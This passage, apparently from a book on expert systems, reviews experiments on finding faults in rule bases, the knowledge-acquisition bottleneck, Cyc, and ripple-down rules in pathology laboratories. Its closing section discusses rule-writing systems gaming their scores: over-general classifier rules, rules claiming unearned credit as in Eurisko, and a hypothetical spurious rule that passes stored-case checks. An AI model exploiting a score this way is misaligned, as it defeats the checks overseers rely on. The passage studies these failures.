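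Very few researchers have measured how well people find faults by reading rules. *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (1995) describes the most relevant experiment, which Miller, Hayes and Mirsky ran for the American nuclear regulator and the electricity industry. It lasted three days and had 20 participants, mostly from nuclear utilities and other organisations with relevant expertise. They worked on two real expert systems, one for tracking emergency procedures at a reactor and one for assessing a reactor's safety.

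The researchers assigned ten people to each system. Each person used four methods in sequence, which involved either tracing the system's requirements to its rules or inspecting the rules directly. Half of each group worked by hand, while the other half also had results from a real or simulated checking program.

Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* reports that the researchers planted faults in both systems. The groups with a checker's results found almost twice as many faults as the groups without them, took 18% less time, and raised half as many false alarms. Those with VERITE, an improved version of COVER, found 59% of the faults. Those with MetaCheck, a simulated tool that used extra engineering information about the systems, found 69%.

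These figures imply that the people working by hand found roughly a third of the faults. Even people using the best tool missed nearly a third. Those working by hand were trained, had relevant expertise and knew they were looking for mistakes, so a maintainer reading through rules on an ordinary day would probably do worse. But each group had only about five people, and they had three days to learn an unfamiliar system. Somebody who had worked on it for years might have found more.

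Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai at the University of Minnesota made a different comparison, using a small system of 41 rules about making computer chips. They planted faults that could plausibly arise when people specify, design or write such a system. Preece gives the share of each type of fault that three methods found.

| Method | Specification faults | Design faults | Faults in writing the rules |
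|---|---|---|---|
| Simple automatic checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Test cases chosen to exercise the rules | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Test cases chosen from the requirements | 75% | 92% | 62% |

The method that found the most specification and design faults did not involve looking at the rules, so it would have worked equally well on a neural network. Choosing tests by reading the rules was better at finding mistakes in the rules themselves. Preece cautions that the checker was very basic and that the system was small enough to test completely, which is rarely true of industrial systems.

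In an experiment at the University of Savoie, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet planted faults in three versions of a 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace faults. One tool checked for redundancy and conflict, another checked for missing rules, and a third generated test cases. Together the tools found at least 61% of the faults in each version. Fewer than 29% of the faults they found were found by more than one tool, so a team using only one would have missed many that another could catch.

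Despite these results, a survey that Preece cites found that developers of business systems used human inspection more than any other method. Preece considers human inspection arguably the least reliable method. People who argue that readable rules are easier to oversee usually have this method in mind.

All three experiments used planted mistakes rather than faulty rules selected for their high scores, so a gamed rule could be harder to find. None of the experiments varied the size of the rule base, so they can't show how quickly people's performance falls as a system grows.

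### Small transparent models and lay readers

Later experiments had many more participants but much simpler models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed weights and added the results. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the model's prediction. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. About 3,800 people took part across a series of experiments.

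People who could see the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Seeing how a model worked also made people worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded people and distracted them from the odd combination of rooms.

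This result counts against the claim that transparency helps people notice faults. The participants had a complete and accurate description of the model, short enough to read in a few seconds, and could do the arithmetic themselves. They could explain its behaviour better but were less likely to correct it when it went badly wrong.

Lage and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested small sets of rules, which are closer to an expert system. They varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts they defined, and how often terms recurred. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or decide whether it would change if one fact changed. More complex rules generally took longer to use, and new concepts slowed people down the most. Complexity had less effect on accuracy.

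Expert systems contain many such concepts, because each rule in a chain defines something for the next rule to use. In the car example, a reader has to keep track of "weak battery" to get from the headlights to the engine. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that each extra concept makes a rule base slower to read, even if the reader eventually gets the right answer. A maintainer with a deadline might stop before finding it.

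Neither result applies directly to someone like an XCON maintainer. The participants were mostly members of the public doing a short online task. A maintainer has months of practice, can trace a run, and can ask a hardware expert whether a configuration makes sense. But maintainers also have far more rules to read and must decide which question to ask, whereas Lage and colleagues gave their participants the question. Maintainers' experience might make up for these difficulties in a system of a few hundred rules. To find out whether it still would with several thousand, researchers would need to plant the same faults in rule bases of different sizes and have experienced maintainers look for them.

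## The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck and Cyc

Researchers who plant a fault in a rule base know how to repair it, because they still have the original rule. A maintainer who finds a real fault has to get the correct knowledge, usually from an expert. Getting knowledge out of experts and into rules was so slow and expensive that AI researchers called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, an unusually direct attempt to address this problem, in which people typed in the common sense that other programs lacked.

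### What experts could not put into words

Edward Feigenbaum led the Stanford group that built MYCIN and DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of molecules. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he called acquiring knowledge of a field "the bottleneck problem" in building useful programs. Experts worked largely by rules of thumb and good guesses. They were willing to share these but often couldn't, because an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Feigenbaum thought this was why doctors and researchers still needed long apprenticeships.

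The solution was a knowledge engineer, who worked through many specific problems with the expert and turned the expert's decisions into rules. For PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung diseases at a San Francisco hospital, the engineers extracted 55 rules from 100 cases. The expert was sometimes surprised or frustrated by gaps in the rules and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules. On 150 new cases, PUFF and the expert agreed about 90–100% of the time, depending on the disease and how closely their diagnoses had to match.

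PUFF took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 weeks of work by the engineers, which Feigenbaum considered surprisingly fast. That is less than an hour per rule for the expert and possibly almost 15 hours for the engineers. And PUFF was an easy case, with a narrow subject, one main expert, and an inference engine borrowed from MYCIN.

Other projects had no single expert to ask. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the parts that move paper through a copier. Some engineers specialised in rollers, and others in belts or vacuum systems. Some could produce plausible designs but couldn't work out whether those designs would perform well. A maintainer who found a bad rule in Pride would first have to work out who knew enough to correct it. Pride's builders assumed that some knowledge would always be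 missing, so they had the program prompt the engineer for a decision when a design broke a constraint and the stored advice didn't help.

### Seeing a fault without knowing the fix

A real rule from PUFF shows how the bottleneck limits repairs. The rule treats a patient as very likely to have emphysema if all four of these conditions hold:

- the airways are at least mildly obstructed
- the lungs are at least mildly impaired in passing gas into the blood
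- total lung capacity is at least 110% of the predicted value
- the percentage of that capacity still filled after breathing out is at least 10 points above the prediction

Suppose a competitive swimmer with a lung capacity of 112% meets all four conditions, but a scan shows no emphysema. A maintainer could find the rule in minutes and see exactly why it fired. Either raising the threshold to 115% or adding the condition "and the patient is not a competitive swimmer" would correct the diagnosis.

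The rule's text doesn't help the maintainer choose. The 110% figure might reflect something about diseased lungs, or it might be a round number that worked on the first 100 cases. If the maintainer raises it, PUFF could miss emphysema in other patients. No medical textbook contained these rules, so the maintainer would have to ask the expert, who might not know where the figure came from either.

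The exception for swimmers looks safest because it doesn't affect anyone else. A maintainer who doesn't know the reason for a fault therefore has a good motive to make the narrowest possible repair, even if it leaves most of the problem in place. If swimming explains the large lungs, the same fault might appear in rowers. If it doesn't, PUFF will now miss emphysema in swimmers who have it.

According to Bobrow and colleagues, DEC added about 2,500 rules to XCON after the first version. Slightly less than 40% of these were major refinements of XCON's knowledge, and another 10% were minor ones. The rest handled new types of computer or extended XCON's task. Some repairs required redesigning a whole set of rules because a new rule interacted with existing ones.

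### Finding the right representation

Even an articulate expert can't help much if the program has no suitable place to store the answer. Lenat ran into this problem with Eurisko. He points out that the statement that the size of ships is large could mean at least six things to the program. It could mean that every ship is large, that ships are usually large, or that there are many ships. The other three meanings concern Eurisko's own records, such as how much memory the units describing ships take up. A person knows from context which meaning is intended, but Eurisko needed a separate place for each.

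Before Eurisko could design fleets for the wargame, Lenat's team had to enter 146 units by hand, or about 73 pages at half a page each. Copying existing units made this faster. Lenat made the unit for the energy gun by editing the one for nuclear missiles, and less than 14 minutes later he made the unit for the gun's chances of hitting by editing another missile unit. At that pace, entering all 146 would take about 33 hours, plus the time needed to decide what they should contain.

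Lenat (1980), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, suggested that programs could eventually escape the bottleneck by making discoveries themselves. Eurisko's discoveries made him more aware of the problem of representation. A blog post, *Doug Lenat* (2023), reproduces a passage in which Lenat and Brown divide the bottleneck into two problems: building tools that help people enter knowledge, and finding a suitable representation for it. Most researchers had worked on tools, but Lenat and Brown thought representation was "just as serious a contributor".

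DENDRAL shows how much a suitable representation can help. It stored molecules as atoms joined by bonds, which is how chemists already thought of them. Feigenbaum reports that chemists did most of the later work of extending its knowledge, and that the program needed only one major rewrite in nine years. Chemists who could add a rule themselves did not have to explain it to an engineer first.

### A program that wrote rules for experts to check

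Feigenbaum's group also built a program, META-DENDRAL, that wrote rules for DENDRAL. The rules described how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that splits them into fragments and measures the pieces. META-DENDRAL started with measurements of molecules whose structures were already known, and worked in three stages:

1. It interpreted each measurement as the result of a possible break, and added up the evidence for each type of break.
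2. It started with the most general rule possible, roughly "anything breaks off anything", and tried increasingly specific versions. It kept those with evidence in their favour and stopped when a rule applied to too few molecules.
3. It tested the remaining rules against contrary evidence, merged any that relied on the same evidence, and made others more general or more specific.

In some tests, META-DENDRAL recreated rules that the group had obtained from experts. It also found rules for a family of complex molecules that chemists had not fully worked out. Experts judged these rules excellent, and a major chemistry journal published a paper describing them.

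With META-DENDRAL, experts checked rules instead of writing them. This is attractive if experts can recognise a good rule more easily than they can state one. But META-DENDRAL had two advantages that few other programs shared. Chemists had already agreed on a notation, and the program could test every rule against measurements. Experts checking rules about copier design or lung disease would have had to rely more on their own judgment, or wait for enough cases.

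### Cyc's plan

Most expert systems failed on problems their builders had not foreseen, a weakness known as brittleness. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper about Cyc, gives the example of a program that diagnoses skin diseases. If somebody described a rusty car to it, the program might look for a disease that causes reddish-brown patches, because it has no rule that inanimate objects don't get diseases. A maintainer could add an exception for cars, but the program would make the same mistake with a bicycle.

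Fixing the whole class of mistakes requires knowing which things are inanimate, and no specialist would think to mention that in an interview. Lenat wanted to put such knowledge in one large knowledge base that any expert system could use.

Lenat didn't think a program could learn common sense by reading. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the police, and that it would mean the demonstrators if the last words were "advocated violence". A program needs common sense to understand such sentences, so it can't easily learn common sense from them. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat called the lack of a knowledge base like Cyc the major bottleneck to automated knowledge acquisition.

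*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) sets out a ten-year plan based on a one-volume encyclopedia. A small team would first encode about 400 articles of very different types, along with what a reader must already know to understand them. Then 10 to 50 less specialised workers would add the other 30,000 or so. A worker entering an article about an alloy could copy the entry for a similar alloy and change the details. The paper estimates about 150 person-years of work, at one paragraph per person per day.

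The plan assumed that later articles would need fewer new common-sense entries. In autumn 1985, an average article required dozens. The Cyc team guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one new entry per ten articles. Over 30,000 articles, that rate would add 3,000 entries, compared with 720,000 at two dozen per article.

Cyc would also help its users write new entries. If its knowledge base contained an analogy between treating an infection and fighting a war, and a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy, it could propose a medical version of the rule and make most of the substitutions itself. A person would still have to decide whether the new rule was any good, because an analogy can be sound but almost useless. Lenat and colleagues give the joking example that juries and doughnuts both come in twelves.

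### Repairing "coke is hard"

The first encyclopedia article the Cyc team encoded was about coke, a fuel made from coal. The article described coke as hard, grey and porous, so the team created an entry that included "hardness: High" and "porosity: High".

This looked right until the team tried to answer questions with it. Coke is hard compared with coal but not compared with steel or diamonds. The encyclopedia's author had meant that coke was hard for a fuel, and anyone reading Cyc's entry would probably have used common sense to fill in the same comparison, which made the fault difficult to see by reading.

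The team could have added exceptions saying that steel and diamonds are harder. They instead replaced the two slots with new ones that compared coke only with other solid fuels. These worked but took up a large part of the entry, and would have needed counterparts for every other property. The team then replaced them with a single general slot:

$$\text{relative magnitude}=\frac{\text{actual value}}{\text{value expected for things of that kind}}$$

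On an invented scale where solid fuels have an average hardness of 2 and coke has a hardness of 4, coke's relative hardness is 2. If steel has a hardness of 8, it is harder than coke, but coke is still hard for a fuel.

The repair was structural, because the same slot could be used for small wings on a bird or high porosity in a rock. But the team had to notice what kind of mistake they had made and invent a new concept to fix it. An expert on coke would have been little help, since the team already had the facts.

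The team also moved information from particular entries to more general ones. Their entry for irrigation began with a long description of how to irrigate a field. Almost all of it applied to transporting anything, so they moved it to the entry for transporting. They could then quickly describe evaporation, clouds and rain as other ways of transporting water. An editor could correct a mistake in the general description once for all of these, but a bad edit would also affect them all.

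The plan included several ways to notice mistakes. For each article, the team would write questions that Cyc should then be able to answer, and they would occasionally repeat old questions to check that later changes hadn't broken anything. Cyc would also check that people used each slot correctly, for instance by testing whether an example of a concept met the concept's definition. Lenat and colleagues expected to need thousands of constraints like this one to stop a large group of workers from using the same slot in different ways.

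### Contradictions and contexts

Many common-sense statements are only usually true. For example, you can see people's noses but not their hearts, unless it is completely dark or you are watching heart surgery. Cyc's builders first tried to make each assertion as independent of its circumstances as possible, and put all the assertions into one pool. They later divided the knowledge base into contexts, which are sets of assertions that share assumptions, unlike XCON's contexts, which were subtasks.

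Suppose Cyc has to work out whether a burglar in a dark cellar can see the owner's nose. The assertion "you can see people's noses" belongs to an everyday context, which assumes enough light to see by. The context of total darkness lacks this assumption, so Cyc has to add it as a condition when importing the assertion. The result, "if there is enough light, you can see people's noses", doesn't conflict with "you cannot see anything".

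Contexts make some repairs easier, because an editor can change the rules for the dark without changing the everyday ones. But they work only if somebody has recorded the right assumptions. Without a record that the everyday context assumes enough light, Cyc could import the assertion unchanged and conclude that the burglar can see the nose. XCON's experts left out conditions in much the same way, and a missing assumption is no easier to spot than a missing condition.

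Dividing knowledge into contexts can also hide mistakes. Two contexts may contradict each other because they describe different situations or because one of them is wrong. A program that checks for contradictions only within each context will find neither kind.

Cyc's builders had another problem with priorities. At first they gave each assertion a number for how certain it was. If one rule had a certainty of 0.9998 and an editor wanted another to override it, the editor would set the second to 0.9999. A colleague who wanted a third rule to fall between them would have to choose something like 0.99985. The numbers would then no longer measure anyone's confidence in the rules, and a reader couldn't tell from a rule's number which other rule it was meant to override.

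Lenat writes that this scheme becomes unmanageable when dozens of people make up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc's builders replaced most of the numbers with explicit statements that one assertion was less likely than another, so an editor could question each comparison separately. The change made Cyc easier to read, but by then the team had spent years on a method that did not suit a knowledge base of that size.

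### A million assertions

By 1995, Cyc had taken about 100 person-years of work. It contained about 100,000 concepts and a million assertions entered by hand. These figures allow a rough comparison with those for PUFF and XCON.

| System | Rules or assertions | Work | Per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF | 55 | Under 20 person-weeks | Over 140 |
| XCON, after the first version | About 2,500 | Over 50 person-years | Under 50 |
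| Cyc, by 1995 | About 1,000,000 | About 100 person-years | About 10,000 |

Cyc's rate is much higher mainly because many of its assertions are tiny. "Surgeons are doctors" counts as one, whereas PUFF's rule for emphysema had four conditions and needed an expert. XCON's total includes work on the program as well as on its rules. The table therefore shows that people could enter simple facts quickly, but not that Cyc's builders had eased the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

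Lenat calls the exact number of assertions in Cyc a red herring. His example is occupations, of which Cyc covered about a thousand. Instead of writing about a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons", the team wrote one general assertion that two occupations are usually independent unless one is a type of the other. A larger total could therefore mean that the knowledge base was worse organised.

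In 1995 Lenat described Cyc as reaching closure and expected it to start learning much more from text. Lenat and Marcus report that by 2023 it had tens of millions of hand-written assertions. The supply of common sense left to encode does not seem to have run out, as the 1985 plan predicted it would, though some of the growth may have come from specialised knowledge that the plan did not include.

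These figures are all from Lenat and his colleagues, and they measure how much people put in. The 1985 plan proposed more revealing measures, such as how often a new article required a change to the language and how much other programs improved when connected to Cyc. To judge whether Cyc made repairs easier, we would also need to know how long its editors took to correct a wrong answer and how often a correction caused another wrong answer.

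Cyc may be more useful for noticing mistakes. Lenat describes a working prototype that searched databases for violations of common sense, such as records showing that an employee was hired before being born or charged dinners in several cities on the same night. COVER could find an impossible combination in a set of rules only if somebody had declared it impossible. A program with enough general knowledge about birth, travel and meals could infer that these records were wrong, even in cases nobody had thought to forbid.

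## Ripple-down rules: repairing one case at a time for years

Cyc's builders tried to get around the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck by entering general knowledge in advance. Paul Compton, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, and his colleagues developed ripple-down rules, a method in which an expert adds knowledge only when the system has made a mistake on a real case. Pathology laboratories have used the method since about 1990, and their logs are the best evidence that case-by-case repair can stay quick as a rule base grows.

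### GARVAN-ES1

The method grew out of GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that added comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners interpret thyroid tests. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), it was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use and was maintained continuously from 1984 until at least 1989.

Compton was responsible for maintaining it. Compton (2013) recalls in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* that over four years the knowledge base doubled in size and its accuracy rose from 96% to 99.7%. Errors fell from 40 in a thousand to 3, but the maintainers had to add as much knowledge as it had taken to reach 96%.

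Repairs could also do damage elsewhere. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* states that new rules invariably affected earlier performance in expert systems of the time.

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition*, blamed GARVAN-ES1's problems on a misunderstanding about experts. They argued that experts always justify a decision rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification depends on the context. For example, a mechanic who is asked why a car's battery must be weak might answer that the headlights are dim. This is a good answer if everyone can see that the lenses are clean. If there were a muddy car next to it, the mechanic would probably mention the lenses too. Problems arise when a knowledge engineer writes down the first answer as a general rule.

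This fits XCON, whose experts also left out obvious conditions. "Never" is probably too strong, since chemists extended DENDRAL's rules themselves. But the method depends only on the weaker claim that experts find it easier to say how two cases differ than to state a rule that covers every case.

### How a repair works

When the program gives a wrong conclusion, the repair has four steps:

1. The expert supplies the right conclusion.
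2. The program finds the rule that gave the wrong one, and retrieves the case that originally prompted someone to write that rule. Compton and Jansen call this a cornerstone case.
3. The expert picks at least one feature that distinguishes the new case from the cornerstone case.
4. The program turns the chosen features into a new rule, attaches it to the faulty rule as an exception, and stores the new case with it.

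The old rule stays exactly as it was. In the purest versions of the method, Richards writes, nobody ever changes or deletes a rule.

Suppose a mechanic sees car A and writes the only rule in a garage's knowledge base, which is that dim headlights mean a weak battery. Then cars B and C come in.

| Car | Headlights | Lenses | Age of battery | Engine turns over | Right conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
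| A | Dim | Clean | 6 years | Slowly | Weak battery |
| B | Dim | Muddy | 6 years | Normally | Wash the lenses |
| C | Dim | Muddy | 7 years | Slowly | Weak battery |

The program wrongly diagnoses a weak battery in car B. The mechanic compares it with car A, picks out the muddy lenses as a difference, and adds an exception: if the lenses are muddy, wash them.

Car C's lenses are muddy too, so the program recommends washing them, but this time the battery really is weak. The mechanic notices that it is seven years old and proposes another exception: if the battery is over five years old, then it is weak. This sounds sensible, but the program checks it against car B, which had a healthy six-year-old battery. The new rule would give car B the wrong conclusion, so the program rejects it. The mechanic looks again for a difference between the two cars and finds that car C's engine turns over slowly.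 The knowledge base is now:

- If the headlights are dim, then the battery is weak. (Car A)
  - Except: if the lenses are muddy, then wash them. (Car B)
    - Except: if the engine turns over slowly, then the battery is weak. (Car C)

The program follows the exceptions down as far as their conditions hold, and the last rule that holds gives the conclusion. It has to check the newest rule only against car B, because car A has clean lenses and never reaches that rule. XCON's maintainers had no guarantee like the one ripple-down rules provide, which is that an exception can change the outcome only for cases that would otherwise have received the conclusion it corrects, however many other rules there are.

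The check depends heavily on which cases the program has stored. If car B's battery had been two years old, the program would have accepted the rule about old batteries and given bad advice on the next muddy car with a healthy six-year-old battery. The program also stores only the cases that led to a change to its rules. If it had given correct advice on a thousand muddy cars, it would have stored only car B, and a new exception could spoil the advice for many of the others and still pass the check.

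### Simulated experts

A laboratory report often needs several comments, but the original method could give only one conclusion per case. Kang, Preston and Compton's *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* describes a version that can give several. In this version, a new rule may apply to many stored cases, so the program shows them to the expert one at a time. The expert adds conditions until the rule excludes every stored case that should not get its conclusion.

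Kang and colleagues tested this version on three collections of cases, one from GARVAN-ES1, with a second program standing in for the expert. They varied how skilfully this program chose the conditions. When it chose them with some skill, the resulting knowledge bases made about as many errors on unseen cases as rules derived by machine learning, though machine learning was slightly better after a large number of cases.

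The simulated expert did worse when it picked differences at random. Its rules still had to pass the same check against stored cases, so the check alone can't ensure good repairs, and the expert also has to know which differences matter.

### Years of laboratory records

PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in routine use, wrote interpretations of chemical pathology results. Kang and colleagues report that it went into use with about 200 rules and grew to about 1,800. An expert added all the rules and needed a programmer only to set up the data at the start. By contrast, when XCON had 850 rules, DEC had 12 people looking after it.

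Later systems were much larger in total. UNSW's *RDR slides* summarise the logs of a very large private pathology practice, where pathologists added 16,558 rules while the software interpreted 6,302,456 cases, or about one rule for every 380 cases. Adding the rules took 353 hours, or 77 seconds per rule, whereas PUFF's expert had spent almost an hour on each. The comparison is a little unfair, because a PUFF rule had to work on its own and an exception may need only one condition, but the gap is still very large.

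These totals seem to cover seven of the practice's 20 knowledge bases. If so, those seven averaged about 2,400 rules each, far fewer than XCON's 6,200.

In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), Compton, Peters and colleagues examined several years of logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells ripple-down software to laboratories. Experts were still adding knowledge after years of use, and could do so very quickly regardless of the size or age of the knowledge base. Richards similarly reports that adding a rule with the company's software took about a minute on average, even when there were thousands of rules. This supports the optimists about readable systems, because the effort per repair stayed roughly level, which did not happen with XCON.

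The logs show that laboratories kept using the method, but without a controlled comparison they can't show how the same pathologists would have done with another one. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* had argued that tools of this kind needed an experiment to show how effective they were.

*Auto-Validation with RippleDown®* (Compton, 2013), a white paper about the company's product, gives the most detailed figures. It covers 185 knowledge bases in 12 laboratories from April to September 2011. The numbers of reports in the table are approximate and partly calculated from the paper's percentages.

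| What happened to the report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The software produced it | 7.5 million | All reports |
| The laboratory sent it without a check | 6.4 million | 85.4% of all reports |
| A person checked it | 1.1 million | 14.6% of all reports |
| The checker changed it | 106,000 | 9.7% of checked reports |
| An expert added a rule | 3,700 | 3.5% of changed reports |

(The paper also gives 7.5 million as the number sent without a check, but its percentages work only if that is the total.)

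Few of the changes led to new rules, partly because many did not correct mistakes. Trainee pathologists liked to reword comments in their own style, and some comments were notes to laboratory staff, who deleted them before sending the report. Compton therefore considers the rate of new rules, about 0.3% of checked reports, the best measure of genuine errors.

That rate also depends on how willing people are to write rules. One laboratory used the software for detailed letters about bone density. It checked every letter, changed 2.5% of them, and added rules for 53% of those it changed, or about 1.3% of all its letters. That is roughly four times the overall rate. Compton thinks the laboratory was improving its letters in a highly complex field. Other laboratories may have had as many things to improve but corrected them by hand.

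A falling correction rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. In one knowledge base, checkers initially changed about 7% of reports, but the rate fell almost to zero after an expert added seven rules. The laboratory then sent out more reports automatically. The correction rate for the remaining reports rose, and experts added another 43 rules. Later the rate fell to zero again without any new rules. Compton suspects that the checkers had decided their small changes weren't worth making.

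### The reports nobody read

Compton concludes that the software gave appropriate advice in 98.5% of cases. That figure counts every unchanged report as appropriate, including the 6.4 million that nobody checked.

The unchecked reports were probably more reliable than the others. Experts could see how often each type of report had gone out unchanged, and they allowed automatic release only when that record satisfied them. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2019) also states that an expert must approve every first-of-a-kind report before release. But even if only one unchecked report in a thousand was wrong, 6,400 wrong reports would have gone out in six months, more than the number of new rules.

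The software can keep sampling reports after an expert allows automatic release. If the expert sets the level at 95%, it picks one report in 20 at random for a person to check. The chance that at least one of ten reports with the same fault reaches a checker is then

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

With a hundred such reports, the chance is over 99%. A checker should therefore see common faults fairly soon, though perhaps not rare ones, and still has to recognise them as faults.

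The white paper describes a better test, which other researchers carried out on Valab, a more conventional rule-based system for deciding which laboratory results to release. Experts reviewed the same 591 blood reports that Valab had processed. Valab had released 29% of the reports that the experts' consensus would have held back, though the experts differed among themselves, with some releasing 75% of the reports and others up to 95%. A similar review of the unchecked ripple-down reports would help estimate how many faults people missed, but Compton doesn't report one.

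Noticing faults also takes far more time than repairing them. Compton puts the average time for adding a rule and rechecking the knowledge base at about two minutes, so 3,700 rules would take roughly 125 hours. At only ten seconds each, checking 1.1 million reports would take about 3,000 hours. Pathologists had to check reports anyway, so this work took them little extra time. An organisation whose staff didn't already read its system's output would have to pay people to do so.

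*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* concedes that even fairly complete systems are liable to make "stupid errors". It also argues that automatic searches for missing rules are of little use in practice, because most possible combinations of facts may never occur and experts tend to speculate about combinations they have never seen.

One alternative was to have the program warn people about unusual cases. Richards describes a version of PEIRS-style software that recorded the range of values that had occurred with each conclusion. If a new case had a value outside that range, the program warned the pathologist that the conclusion might be wrong. The researchers had to add filters to stop pointless checks, such as checking ovulation data for male patients. These warnings can draw attention to a fault that nobody anticipated, but not to a bad rule that applies to ordinary-looking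 cases.

### Repeated rules and growing trees

If experts never edit existing rules, they may have to make the same correction in several places. In Richards's example, one rule identifies frogs by their croaking and another by their diet of flies. A toad that croaks and eats flies sets off both rules, so the expert has to add an exception to each.

The version that allows only one conclusion per case has a worse problem. In Richards's example, five rules identify animals, and the expert then wants to classify each animal as a mammal or an amphibian too. The expert has to add a rule to override each of the original five, making ten in total. The version that allows several conclusions needs only eight, and the difference grows as the expert adds more types of conclusion.

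Richards has two replies to the objection about repeated corrections. Commercial software lets the expert write an exception once and then adds it automatically wherever else the same mistake would occur. In real and simulated knowledge bases, experts usually reached a sufficiently precise rule after two or three cases, so the chains of exceptions stayed short. These replies address the work of making repairs fairly well, but they do less to make the knowledge base readable, because automatic copies make it longer and each exception depends on the rules above it. In the garage example, "if the engine turns over slowly, then the battery is weak" applies only to cars with dim headlights and muddy lenses.

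To make a repair, the pathologists looked at a report, one or more stored cases, and the differences between them, without needing to read the whole knowledge base. Their success is therefore evidence for the value of readable cases at least as much as for readable rules. Papers listed on *Paul Compton's home page* take this further by using ripple-down rules as a wrapper around another system. When that system makes a mistake, an expert writes a rule that overrides its answer. In a 2023 paper on credit risk, the underlying system was built with machine learning, and the expert could correct its answers without understanding how it worked.

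Repairs are also easier in some tasks than in others. Writing a comment on one patient's results doesn't change the results of another. Richards describes a variant, nested ripple-down rules, in which some rules define concepts that others use. Changing one concept could then alter others, and the knowledge base became harder to keep consistent. XCON's rules also depended on one another, so its maintainers would probably have had similar trouble with ripple-down rules.

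No part of the pathology systems searched for a higher score. If a program wrote the exceptions and kept any that passed the check, it might repair the case of car C with the rule "if the number plate ends in 7, then the battery is weak". The rule would pass as long as car B's plate ended in something else. A mechanic would reject it immediately because number plates have nothing to do with batteries, but the stored cases don't contain that knowledge.

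## Score exploitation in other systems that write readable rules or code

Other systems besides Eurisko have written their own rules or code and kept whatever scored well. The oldest are learning classifier systems, which the computer scientist John Holland developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The newest use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write programs. People can read what these systems produce, so we can ask whether anyone caught their exploits that way.

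### Rules that are too general

A classifier system holds a population of if-then rules, each with a strength based on the rewards it has earned. When several rules match a situation, they bid for control, and stronger rules bid more. The system also adds altered copies of its rules to the population, making more copies of the stronger ones.

Imagine a machine with two buttons and a light that is green half the time and red the other half. Two of its rules are:

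1. Whatever the colour of the light, press the left button.
2. If the light is red, press the right button.

The left button pays 1,000 when the light is green and nothing when it is red. The right button pays 300 when the light is red. Rule 1 therefore averages

$$\frac{1000+0}{2}=500,$$

while rule 2 averages 300. When the light is red, both rules match, rule 1 wins by 500 to 300, and the machine earns nothing. It averages 500 a turn, although it would average 650 if rule 2 took over on red.

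Rule 1 is short and covers every situation, which is usually good, so a reader sees no reason to object to it. The fault also depends on the rewards. If the reward for the right button were 600, rule 2 would win on red and rule 1 would do no harm, even though its wording would be the same. Tim Kovacs analyses this dependence in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, which calls such rules the "Achilles' heel" of traditional classifier systems.

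Researchers noticed the trouble because the systems performed badly. Kovacs writes in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* that people had long known the traditional systems adapted poorly even in some relatively simple tasks. In 1995, about ten years after Holland's main papers on the method, Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, a version that judges a rule by how accurately it predicts its reward rather than by the size of the reward.

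| Rule | Predicted reward | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the colour, press left | 500 | 500 |
| If green, press left | 1,000 | 0 |
| If red, press left | 0 | 0 |
| If red, press right | 300 | 0 |

The over-general rule now has the worst score of the four, because its prediction is wrong by 500 every time. The third rule looks pointless but does important work. XCS estimates what each button will pay by averaging the predictions of the matching rules, and gives more weight to accurate ones. If the over-general rule were the only one that recommended pressing left on red, XCS would expect 500 from the left button and still press it. If the third rule is also present and has 19 times as much weight, the estimate falls to

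$$\frac{19\times 0+1\times 500}{20}=25,$$

and XCS presses the right button for 300.

The third rule gets a perfect score for predicting that an action is worthless, so it is a bit like the tautology about the car battery. It does no harm in XCS, because the score only determines how much weight the system gives a rule's prediction, and the system then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Wilson's repair worked against over-general rules across the whole population, so nobody had to find them one at a time.

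### Making rules pay for credit

Classifier systems had another weakness, much closer to H59's trick. Many rules could be active when a reward arrived, and they usually shared it. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) point out in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that a rule could therefore profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action made things worse. They name Eurisko as another system that did not enforce property rights.

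Their own system, Hayek, is a simulated economy of small programs called agents. One agent at a time owns the world, meaning the puzzle that the agents are working on, and only the owner can act on it or receive a reward. Ownership changes hands by auction:

1. Each agent works out what it would do next and bids what it estimates the result to be worth, up to its total wealth.
2. The highest bidder pays the current owner and takes over.
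3. The new owner acts, collects any reward, and receives the winning bid in the next auction.

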